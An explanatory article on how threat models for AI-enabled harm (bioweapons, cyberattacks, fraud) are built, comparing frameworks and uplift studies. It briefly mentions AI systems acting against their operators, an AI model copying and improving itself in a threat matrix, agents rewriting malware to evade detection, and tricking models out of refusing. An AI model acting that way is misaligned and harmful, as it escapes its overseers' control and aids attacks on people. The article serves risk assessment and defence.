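# Threat models for AI-enabled harm: what they contain and how they are written

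## What is a threat model for AI-enabled harm?

A threat model for AI-enabled harm is a structured account of how someone could use an AI system to do serious damage, or how an AI system could do that damage on its own. It covers who the attacker might be, what they want, what means they have, which steps they must complete, how bad the result would be, and what difference the AI makes. Some threat models are a single paragraph in a company's policy, while others are many pages long and assign a number to every step. Most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks on systems that people depend on, or AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them.

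Threat modelling is the work of producing such an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, defines it as "a structured process for mapping how AI-related risks may materialise". *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, puts more emphasis on the attacker. It describes analysts trying to anticipate how various people or groups might use the most capable models to cause harm. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to the points where AI would help, or start with what a model can do and work forward to its misuse. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches.

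Usage of the term varies for harms that no person intends. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who means to do harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the broader term "risk modeling" because some AI risks have no clear attacker. Mass unemployment through automation is an example. An AI system that pursues an aim nobody gave it is harder to classify, since no human intends the result. Developers' policies often cover this case, and it counts as a threat if the AI system itself is considered the actor.

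### Attacks on an AI system and harm done with one

A security engineer's threat model for an AI system will probably list ways to attack the system itself. In prompt injection, an attacker crafts an input that makes the model behave in ways its operator did not want. An attacker might also copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it without the developer's controls, or slip corrupted examples into the training data.

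People who worry about AI-enabled harm use "threat model" in a different sense, in which the target is, for example, a hospital network or a city's population, and the AI system is the attacker's tool or the attacker itself. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) call the two senses "effect on model" and "effect on world". They found that MITRE ATLAS, the best-known catalogue of attacks in this area, dealt almost entirely with effects on models, and they urged its owners to extend it to the harm that people could do with models.

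An attack on an AI system and an attack on the world can be part of the same plot. A criminal who wants a model's help may first have to trick it out of refusing. In Ee and colleagues' scheme, an attack on the world can start with a successful attack on a model or with a model that has too few safeguards. Writers of threat models still have to decide what to leave out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous abilities, covers a user who gets a model's help along a path to misuse. It excludes prompt injection, tampering with a model's tools and corrupted training data. From here on, "threat model" means an account of harm in the world, which includes an attack on an AI system only as a step towards that harm.

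### Origins in software security

Software engineers were modelling threats long before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. They list the parts of a system worth protecting (its assets), who might attack them and where an attacker could get in, preferably before the design is final. A body of work on how attackers behave developed alongside this practice.

Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into seven ordered stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file or tool (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), uses it to trigger a flaw (exploitation), plants software that stays in place (installation), opens a channel to control that software remotely (command and control), and carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing data (actions on objectives). The attacker has to complete every stage, so a defender who blocks any one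 stops the attack.

MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, is more detailed than the Kill Chain. In 2023 Ee and colleagues counted 14 "tactics" in it, meaning objectives such as evading a defence, and more than 300 "techniques" for reaching them. The tactics have no fixed order, and attackers can skip them or return to them. MITRE draws the entries mainly from public reports of incidents, so a security team can look up what a particular group has done and rehearse against it. In a 2020 survey of large and medium-sized firms in the UK, the US and Australia, 81% used ATT&CK. Ee and colleagues prefer it to the Kill Chain, which they consider idealised, since real attackers do not always follow it, and perhaps too simple for the variety of risks from AI. Most AI threat models still use the Kill Chain's central idea that a path fails if one step fails.

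### Why AI needs threat models before the attack

ATT&CK is based on observed attacks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that this suits incident investigation but fits poorly with the decision to release a new AI model, when the developer has to reason about people who have not acted yet. Zhang's main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download. After release, their developers can't withdraw them, monitor their use or repair their safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can still cut off a user, but it too has to decide on release before the public has tried the model. For a harm like an engineered epidemic, a record of incidents would exist only after an epidemic had happened.

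Threat models for AI rest on weaker evidence than risk estimates in nuclear engineering, where engineers can use the rates at which components have failed in the past. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers mostly lack such rates and rely on expert judgement, tabletop exercises in which people play through a scenario, and the history of comparable technologies. It asks for a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if that pathway is unlikely, but warns developers about becoming too speculative. Nobody has a sharp test for what counts as too speculative.

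### The basic terms

A small criminal group that wants to lock a hospital's files and demand money for them is an example of a threat actor, which is the person, group, state or AI system whose actions lead to the harm. The harm pathway is the ordered set of steps from the actor's intention to the harm. Here, the group must find a way into the network, spread through it, lock the files and collect a ransom. A step that most would-be actors fail is a bottleneck. If the bottleneck is spreading through the network unnoticed, an AI system that guides the group through the network could determine whether the attack succeeds. Using AI to write a better ransom note would change almost nothing, because the group could have written a note without it.

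The baseline is what the actor could do without the AI system, using search engines, existing criminal tools, hired help or other AI systems. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds beyond that baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating this increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

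Choosing a baseline is harder than defining one. The same work points out that a baseline may or may not include today's AI systems and, if it does, may count a company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. These choices can change the answer for the same new model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if models are always compared with those already on the market, each release adds a little risk and raises the baseline, so the total risk can grow very quickly. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this problem, but a developer who uses one may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and the Forum left the question open.

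Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's or group's performance when they use an AI system, but organizations define the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks. In a 2024 document, OpenAI used it for the difference between one model version and the next, a comparison that involved no humans. A claim of uplift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who used which AI system and what the comparison group was.

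AI can add marginal risk without giving existing attackers any uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates risk from four quantities: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. With invented numbers, suppose twenty groups each attack one hospital a year, 5% of attacks succeed and each success causes $10 million in harm. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If an AI system doubles the success rate, it adds another $10 million. If it instead does nothing for those twenty groups but attracts forty new ones that succeed only 2.5% of the time, it also adds $10 million. For the most sophisticated intrusions, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly assumes that AI draws in less skilled attackers, most of whom fail, and that the extra harm comes from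 the number of attempts.

Three more terms describe how developers respond to these threats. A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, a task that matters to a threat model. It may be an automated set of questions or exercises, a session in which experts play the attacker, or a trial that compares people with and without the AI. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer's rules require stronger safeguards. A safety framework is the published policy that contains those rules, including which dangerous capabilities the developer tracks and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic and OpenAI published early examples in late 2023, and Zhang surveyed twelve developers that had one in April 2026. The rules take the basic form "if the model can do X, then we do Y", where Y might be admitting only verified users or,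 as with Anthropic's Mythos model and its cyber abilities, withholding a model from the general public.

### What a threat model is for

A threat model guides decisions about which tests to run, where to set thresholds and which safeguards to build. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a process in which developers first write step-by-step scenarios of how a model's abilities could lead to harm, then use them to design evaluations and mitigations.

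In the hospital case, a bottleneck inside the network calls for a test in a simulated network. A quiz on computer security would be cheaper but wouldn't test that bottleneck. The choice of actor also affects the scoring. Testers often give a model several tries and count the task as solved if at least one works, written as pass@5 for five tries or pass@100 for a hundred. Zhang asks which better matches the actor's time and money. A patient group with funds can make a hundred tries, while an impulsive amateur may give up after five.

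A threshold also has to specify whom the AI would be helping. "Significant help" has no fixed meaning otherwise, because advice that greatly improves a beginner's chances may be useless to a specialist. The right safeguards depend on the actor too. Refusals and monitoring can do a good deal to stop a beginner who uses a public chatbot. They do nothing against a state that steals the weights, a threat that calls for better security around the weights, and they offer little protection once a developer has published the weights for download.

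Touzet and colleagues observe that, in practice, attempts to quantify AI risk tend to focus on whatever can already be measured, without a detailed scenario to show which measurements matter. Test scores are the easiest thing for developers to measure about a model.

### Why a test score does not state a risk

In biology, leading language models outperform experts on some benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this means a beginner with a chatbot can now do an expert's work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, while the rest could use both the internet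 and the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and a pooled analysis done afterward estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task. The range of uncertainty is wide, from a modest loss to a gain of 2.6 times, because so few people finished anything difficult.

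Results differ for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding exercises. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. One of the benchmarks, on long-form virology, showed no such gain.

Neither result is an estimate of risk. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and *FUSE* likewise separates dangerous capability from realised harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters are in place between them. A threat model describes these other factors. Better answers on screen may add little for a lone beginner whose bottleneck is work at the bench, while a trained technician who lacks only the knowledge could gain much more from them. The laboratory trial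 tested inexperienced people working without colleagues for eight weeks with models from mid-2025, so a threat model about an organised team with a year to work and a newer model would need a different trial.

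## What must a threat model specify?

A full threat model has nine components: the actor, the actor's intent, their resources, the target and its existing defences, the steps of the harm pathway, the bottlenecks, the size of the harm, the actor's access to the AI, and the AI's marginal role. Leaving out any one leads to a predictable mistake. Each academic scheme for writing threat models covers only some of the nine.

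### The actor, their aims and their means

A usable threat model describes the actor, whether a person or a group, closely enough for a reader to judge what they could do unaided. "Terrorists" or "a skilled attacker" is too vague. Zhang describes two actors who would look alike under a label such as "moderately capable". One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, has spent months on the plan and has little money. The other is a group of five criminals after quick money, who are better with AI tools but know little about their targets. Since the graduate already has the knowledge, Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning, and would recruit participants with real expertise. For the criminals, Zhang would test whether the model fills gaps in what they know about a target. If the threat model doesn't specify the actor,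 people will assume that a test on one kind of user applies to all of them.

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) distinguishes the operator, who conducts a computer intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it and may be a different person. A well-funded customer can direct several operators at the same victim, each with their own tools, so an analyst who considers only one operator may wrongly expect that operator's arrest to end the attacks.

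Intent covers what the actor wants and how far they will go to get it. Caltagirone and colleagues describe some intruders who take whatever they can easily reach and don't care if they lose access afterwards, and others who keep coming back despite serious countermeasures. A modest obstacle may stop the first kind but not the second. If a threat model leaves out intent, an analyst may plan for the wrong kind of intruder, or assume that everyone who could cause a harm would do so.

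Resources include skill, money, people, equipment and time, and quantities describe them more usefully than adjectives. Skill needs two entries, one for the subject and one for AI, because a biologist who only types questions into a chatbot needs different help from a programmer who can retrain an AI model but knows no biology. Leaving out money or time tends to make an AI model look safer than it is. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger computing budgets went with higher success on cyber tasks, so a test with a small budget can miss what a well-funded group would achieve. Leaving out equipment tends to make a model look more dangerous than it is, because good answers to laboratory questions are less alarming if the actor has no laboratory.

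### The target, the steps and the bottleneck

The target entry should cover the people or organisation under attack, the assets through which the attacker reaches them, and the existing defences for both. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that email filters catch phishing messages (emails that trick people into handing over money or passwords) whether a person or a model wrote them. An analyst who forgets the filters will count every convincing AI-written message as new risk. Defences can also fail under volume. They also warn that AI-generated child sexual abuse material may overwhelm the police who deal with it.

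The steps should be separate enough that an observer could say whether each one succeeded. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a six-step scenario in which criminals attack large corporations. The scenario starts with the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes in a year, continues with the chances of getting through the stages of an attack, and ends with the economic damage. The study estimates AI's effect on only one of the middle stages and states that the result does not cover the whole scenario. Without a list of steps, readers could mistake a high score on one stage for the ability to carry out the whole attack.

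Bottlenecks deserve their own entry in a threat model because an analyst who doesn't know which step is hardest can't tell how much a given kind of AI help matters. Suppose a plan has three steps, and a group has a 90% chance of completing each of the first two but only a 10% chance of completing the last. The plan then has an 8.1% chance of success. If an AI system makes the first step certain, that chance rises to 9%. If the AI instead raises the chance of completing the last step to 20%, the plan's chance of success doubles to 16.2%.

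The entry should state which step stops most people and why it would stop this particular actor. In biology, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier to an attack, and that it may be better to intervene at later steps. This seems very likely for Zhang's graduate, who already has the information.

### The size of the harm and the AI's part in it

A threat model must give a range for the harm from each successful attempt, in a unit such as deaths or dollars. Without this, a frequent nuisance can rank above a rare catastrophe. An analyst could also miss cases in which AI makes each attack more damaging but no more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated that the AI systems of the time raised total risk in seven of its nine scenarios. All four of its factors (actors, attempts, chance of success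 and damage) contributed to the increases. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but the pattern is a reason to include all four factors.

A threat model must specify which AI model the actor uses, through what interface, with which safeguards, and whether they can change it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can customise models with downloadable weights and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them. If the threat model leaves out access, its writer may rely on refusals that the actor can remove with some further training. Recording that a model is "closed" isn't enough, because some companies let customers train their closed models further, which can also weaken the safeguards. A threat model can also overstate access, for example by assuming that a criminal can use a model which its developer offers only to vetted customers.

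Last, the entry should describe the AI's marginal role by giving the step where the AI helps, the kind of help, and the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three test conditions to measure the difference the AI makes: people working with search engines and other ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only condition helps show whether people contribute anything or simply pass on the model's answer.

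Vaccaro and colleagues divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. If 4% of people complete a task unaided and 20% complete it with the model, the uplift ratio is 5. When people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the AI has given people a new capability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. A threat model should include the baseline rate as well as the ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5.

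A threat model that omits the AI's marginal role attributes the entire harm to the AI. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of open language models that can produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens. That information is also on the public internet, so researchers who don't state their baseline can reach opposite conclusions from the same fact.

### Whether to assume intent or estimate it

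Intent is the hardest component to support with evidence, because it leaves fewer traces than money or equipment. Zhang could base spending tiers partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, but there is no comparable record of the intentions of people who have not acted. Even after a computer intrusion, Caltagirone and colleagues expect investigators to know little about the adversary at first. They consider intent critical but leave it out of their model's main entries. Analysts infer it from what the victim had to offer, such as money, secrets or publicity, which they cannot do before an attack because there is no victim yet.

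Intent can also change when the available tools change. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes reasons attackers might adopt language models, such as replacing the people who write phishing emails or targeting many victims at once, but it found that observed adoption was still low. A count of the people who want to commit a crime today may therefore understate how many would want to with a better tool.

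One response is to assume intent. Zhang quotes a 2026 policy in which Meta commits to modeling "competent, incentivized adversaries". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, relies on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model lacks the abilities that misuse requires, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible without estimating how many people would attempt it. This suits decisions that can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights, since one determined person among millions of users may be enough to cause the harm. The drawback is that the result only describes what could happen if somebody tried, so it gives developers no reason to prioritize crimes that many people attempt over crimes that nobody has wanted to commit.

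Governments that have to compare terrorism with floods and power cuts need a likelihood for each. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how officials weigh the intent of malicious actors against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage likelihood. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* instead represents intent by the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year.

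Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to applying engineering methods of estimating risk to terrorism. Terrorists gather information and compare options before they decide, whereas a pump does not time its failure to do the most damage. If officials judge one site the most likely target and fortify it, the attackers may notice and choose another. The original probability was reasonable given what the officials knew, but it is a poor guide to protecting the other sites. Brown and Cox conclude that this use of probabilistic risk assessment is unjustified in general, and that decisions based on it do too little to hedge against surprise.

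Their objection seems strongest for rare attacks by a few careful planners. It matters less for common crimes such as fraud, where many people make similar choices and past cases give a usable rate, so an analyst can reasonably estimate how many people will try. For an engineered epidemic, it is safer to assume that somebody will try, and to label this as an assumption. Analysts can also use evidence about intent without reducing it to one probability. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, favours working from observable indicators, the courses of action open to the attacker, and an explicit account of the possible losses.

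### Three academic schemes

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their framework for models with downloadable weights, and adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, compared with the present situation or with another baseline such as a closed model.
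5. Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk, including by using AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. A 2023 study of AI-written spear-phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) identified the threat but didn't describe existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study with such gaps may still be right, but is not enough on its own to show that open models add risk.

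They also worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and no one had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images altered to depict real people without their consent, because users can adapt an open image model to a specific person, the models run on a phone or laptop, and victims had already suffered harm.

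Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 verdict on security flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. In 2026 Zhang cited early polling of experts which suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, a reader can see which part of the verdict to reconsider.

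Kapoor and colleagues' framework is weaker on the actor, which it covers in the same first step as the misuse and the method. It has no separate entry for intent or the size of the harm. They acknowledge other limits, including that it offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

Zhang's scheme, by contrast, is entirely about the actor. It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

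- **Technical sophistication** runs from typing prompts into an existing chatbot to breakthroughs in what AI can do.
- **Prior domain knowledge** runs from none to mastery of the field in which the harm would occur.
- **Organisational capacity** runs from one to four people who share all the work to an institution of a hundred or more.
- **Operational infrastructure** runs from things anyone can obtain to large, permanent facilities.
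- **Financial capacity** runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time horizon** runs from under a day to more than six months.

The tiers make profiles easier to compare, but the evidence behind them is uneven. For time, Zhang uses 272 terrorism cases with usable dates and a report on computer intrusions, in which the median intruder went undetected for 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch between the terrorism data, which measure preparation, and the intrusion data, which measure time inside a network. Assigning the tiers also requires judgement. Zhang describes the five criminals as having intermediate AI skill and rented infrastructure, yet places them in the tiers for advanced skill and for infrastructure that the actor controls.

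All six attributes are capacities, so the list of tiers leaves out motive, although both of Zhang's example profiles mention one in their descriptions. The scheme also omits the target, the steps and the harm, because Zhang intended it to supply one part of a threat model.

The Diamond Model comes from the investigation of computer intrusions. Caltagirone and colleagues treat an intrusion as a series of events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. "Capability" means the attacker's tools and techniques, from guessing passwords by hand to automated attacks, so it would include an AI system that writes malicious code. "Infrastructure" means the channels the attacker uses, such as email addresses and web domains.

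The four features are drawn as the corners of a diamond, and an investigator can follow the lines between them from what is known to what isn't. For example, a malicious domain may lead to other victims whose computers contacted it. The investigator adds details such as the time, phase, result and resources of each event, gives every entry a confidence value, and links the events in order. Empty entries show what the investigator still needs to find out.

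| Component | Marginal-risk framework | Six attributes | Diamond Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Part of the first step | The whole scheme | Adversary, split into operator and customer |
| Intent | No separate entry | Absent | Optional detail |
| Resources | Part of the first step | Six tiered attributes | Capability, infrastructure and resources |
| Target and defences | Defences have their own step | Absent | Victim and its weaknesses, but not its defences |
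| Steps | Part of the first step | Absent | Ordered events |
| Bottlenecks | No separate entry | Absent | No separate entry |
| Size of harm | No separate entry | Absent | Result of each event, but not its cost |
| Access to the AI | Central for open models | Partly, through technical sophistication | Absent |
| AI's marginal role | Central | Absent | Absent |

The three schemes fit together reasonably well. The marginal-risk framework provides the baseline, Zhang's attributes a precise description of the actor, and the Diamond Model the victim and an ordered path. A combined threat model would still need the bottleneck and the size of the harm.

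### A worked example: fake invoices

Suppose three people use a language model to write fake invoices and send them to small firms. They succeed if an invoice reaches someone who can pay, that person believes it and pays, and the group moves the money before the bank recalls it. The entries below are invented, and the right-hand column lists evidence an analyst could use to check or replace them.

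| Component | Entry | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Three acquaintances with no outside backer, who keep the money themselves | Court records of similar frauds |
| Intent | Quick money; they drop any firm that asks questions and try another | Whether past groups went back to firms that refused to pay |
| Resources | Everyday chatbot skills and a rough idea of how firms handle bills; under $1,000; three people; laptops, email accounts and one bank account; up to a month | Police accounts of what such groups owned and spent |
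| Target and defences | Firms where one person approves and pays bills; spam filters, a phone call to the supplier before a first payment, and bank recalls | How many firms make the call, and how fast banks act |
| Steps | The message reaches someone who can pay; that person believes it and pays; the group moves the money before the bank recalls it | Where past attempts failed |
| Bottleneck | Belief and payment, since most people will ignore or query a bill from an unknown supplier | The share of delivered invoices that firms pay |
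| Size of harm | The value of one invoice per success, which the firm loses unless the bank recovers it | Reported losses, with an allowance for unreported ones |
| Access to the AI | A public chatbot with its usual safeguards, or a downloadable model if the chatbot refuses | Tools found on seized computers |
| AI's marginal role | Fluent wording, details suited to each firm, and more invoices in a day; the baseline is a copied template and a search engine | A comparison of invoices written with and without the model |

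If a bookkeeper phones the real supplier to check a fake invoice, the quality of the invoice hardly matters. An analyst who left defences like this out of the threat model would see only that the AI model can write a flawless invoice, and would overrate the threat.

The baseline also makes the AI's contribution look smaller, since a thief can copy a genuine invoice without writing much. Fluent wording would help a group that writes poorly in the victim's language far more than one that writes well, so the analyst should add language ability to the entry on skill. Sending more invoices could help either group, although filters will stop some of them.

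If the model makes the invoices much more persuasive, the bottleneck may move to the group's only bank account. Once the bank freezes it, further payments are of no use to the group, however well the invoices are written. Putting numbers on the steps would show how much each one matters, but analysts can already see from the written card that they need evidence about banks as well as chatbots.

The entry on access also affects the choice of defences. A thief's request for help with an invoice can look exactly like an honest trader's. Kapoor and colleagues note the same difficulty with searches for software flaws, which are often legitimate. A chatbot that refused all requests for help with invoices would turn away many honest businesses, and the thieves could switch to a downloadable model. Phone calls to suppliers and fast bank recalls are more promising defences, and they work whether or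 not the thieves used AI.

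## In what ways can AI contribute to a harm?

A language model could help the three people who send fake invoices in several ways. It could write in a language none of them speaks, do the work of a fourth person, or let them contact a thousand firms in the time they used to need for ten. These changes affect different parts of the threat model. The table below matches seven types of contribution to the four quantities in the earlier risk calculation: actors, attempts, chance of success and harm.

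| AI's contribution | Main change | Possible further change |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a novice missing knowledge or skill | More actors | Better chance of success for people already trying |
| Replaces missing team members | More actors, since small groups can take on bigger projects | Better chance of success, since fewer people could leak the plan |
| Makes each attempt cheaper or faster | More attempts for the same money | Better chance of success when the actor is racing a defender |
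| Allows more attempts at once | More attempts | Lower chance per attempt, if the actor takes less care over each |
| Raises what experts can achieve | Greater harm from a success | Better chance against well-defended targets |
| Carries out steps autonomously | More attempts, since nobody has to be at the keyboard | Higher or lower chance of success, depending on how well the AI works |
| Helps to avoid detection | Better chance of success | Greater harm, since an intruder can stay longer |

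One case can involve several types of AI contribution. The most important is the one that removes the actor's bottleneck, such as a lack of knowledge or colleagues.

### Knowledge, labour and cost

A chatbot might teach a beginner better than a search engine because it can combine many sources and point out problems the beginner didn't know to ask about. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) illustrates this with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. One proposed reason it failed is that its lead scientist, who had a PhD in virology, didn't appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

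Some laboratory knowledge is hard to put into words. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to help little with muscle memory, such as handling a pipette, but more with undocumented tweaks to a procedure and problems that span several fields. He also points out that if AI makes laboratory work look easier, more groups may try it.

Labour is a separate constraint from knowledge. According to Sandbrink, the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. An AI system that does the work of additional people would therefore help even a group that already has the necessary knowledge.

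Cost matters most for crimes that people commit for money. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs a criminal $3,000 in labour, succeeds 2% of the time and earns $100,000 when it does. The expected return is $2,000, which is less than the attack costs. If AI agents cut the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, although the chance of success and the payoff haven't changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), an account of operations the company disrupted on its own platform, similarly argues that autonomy cuts attackers' costs and leaves the possible payoffs largely unchanged, which makes more targets worth attacking.

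A more autonomous operation isn't necessarily more harmful. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes", and in several of its most serious cases a human directed every step. A threat model that measures harm by degree of autonomy would rank those cases too low.

Autonomy can also make an attack easier to notice. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts described intruders who used freely available AI tools for testing security. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports their finding that these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them. Other attackers use AI to hide. Anthropic found that an espionage group it links to Russia had set up agents that checked whether security products had flagged its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Against this group, a new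 detection rule would protect defenders for much less time than usual.

### Lowering the floor and raising the ceiling

People who discuss AI and weapons often distinguish between lowering the floor, which lets more people cause a harm that is already possible, and raising the ceiling, which makes a worse harm possible. The distinction comes largely from Sandbrink's 2023 paper, although he wrote of lower "barriers" rather than a lower floor.

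Sandbrink expected language models mainly to lower barriers, because they make existing knowledge easier to use. Researchers train biological design tools on biological data and use them to design proteins or other biological agents. He expected these tools mainly to raise the ceiling for people who are already skilled. If both kinds of tool improved, more people could reach a higher ceiling.

Sandbrink's argument for a higher ceiling of harm starts from a hypothesis that natural pathogens face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how severe a disease they cause. Design tools might overcome this trade-off. He considered terrorism with such an agent improbable, since few people would want to cause that much harm and the design would still take skill, time and resources. He also thought that a higher ceiling could change what governments want. The United States left the biological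 weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and could have harmed its own troops. More predictable weapons might appeal to a state that has no use for the existing kind, in which case a higher ceiling would add an actor as well as increase the harm.

Sandbrink described these risks as largely speculative. He expected the boundary between language models and specialised design tools to blur, because language models could let people operate those tools in plain English or become better at design than the tools themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review article, now treats language models, protein and genome models, agents and automated laboratories together. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

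General-purpose agents, meaning language models that can use software and carry out many steps, can't be paired with a single effect. One French-speaking activist used Claude to attack political organisations across Europe. A group of Chinese-speaking operators used it to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and Anthropic says the operators confirmed several in their own laboratory. The activist's campaign looks like a lower floor, while the search for flaws is closer to a higher ceiling. Both relied on the same family of models, so the effect depended on the user.

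So far, there is much more evidence that AI lowers the floor, by reducing the skill an attack requires, than that it raises the ceiling, by making new kinds of attack possible. The FBI warned in November 2026 that an AI attack tool called ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, also said that attackers mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but faster and at greater scale, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

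Speed and scale are hard to classify as changes to either the floor or the ceiling. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using one method with small changes for each. The number of attempts rose, although nobody new gained the ability to attack and no single attack was worse than before. An analyst who considers only the floor and the ceiling would miss the increase.

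### Irregular's matrix

*Threat Models* (2024), by the security firm Irregular, includes a matrix that gives scale its own column. The matrix covers only cyberattacks and crosses five levels of human expertise, plus the AI model itself, with three kinds of upgrade. Irregular sells evaluations of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how people divide up the problem.

| Actor | Expertise upgrade | Scale upgrade | Tools that others build |
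|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Can do harm once they have access | Learns that a cyberattack is an option | Gains access to today's most advanced capabilities |
| Technical non-expert | Can run a whole attack | Learns that a cyberattack is an option | Gets an automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a criminal group | Can attack well-defended targets | Can send targeted phishing messages in bulk | Gets an automated attack tool |
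| Cybersecurity expert | Can run a long, stealthy campaign | Can find and rank targets | Gets an automated attack tool |
| Nation state | Can invent new kinds of attack | Can expand its campaigns enormously | Gets an automated attack tool |
| AI model | Can improve itself | Can copy itself | No entry |

The expertise column covers both lowering the floor and raising the ceiling. At the top, a person with no technical background becomes able to do damage, and further down, a nation state becomes able to do something new. This fits general-purpose AI better than Sandbrink's pairing does, because the same model can have either effect.

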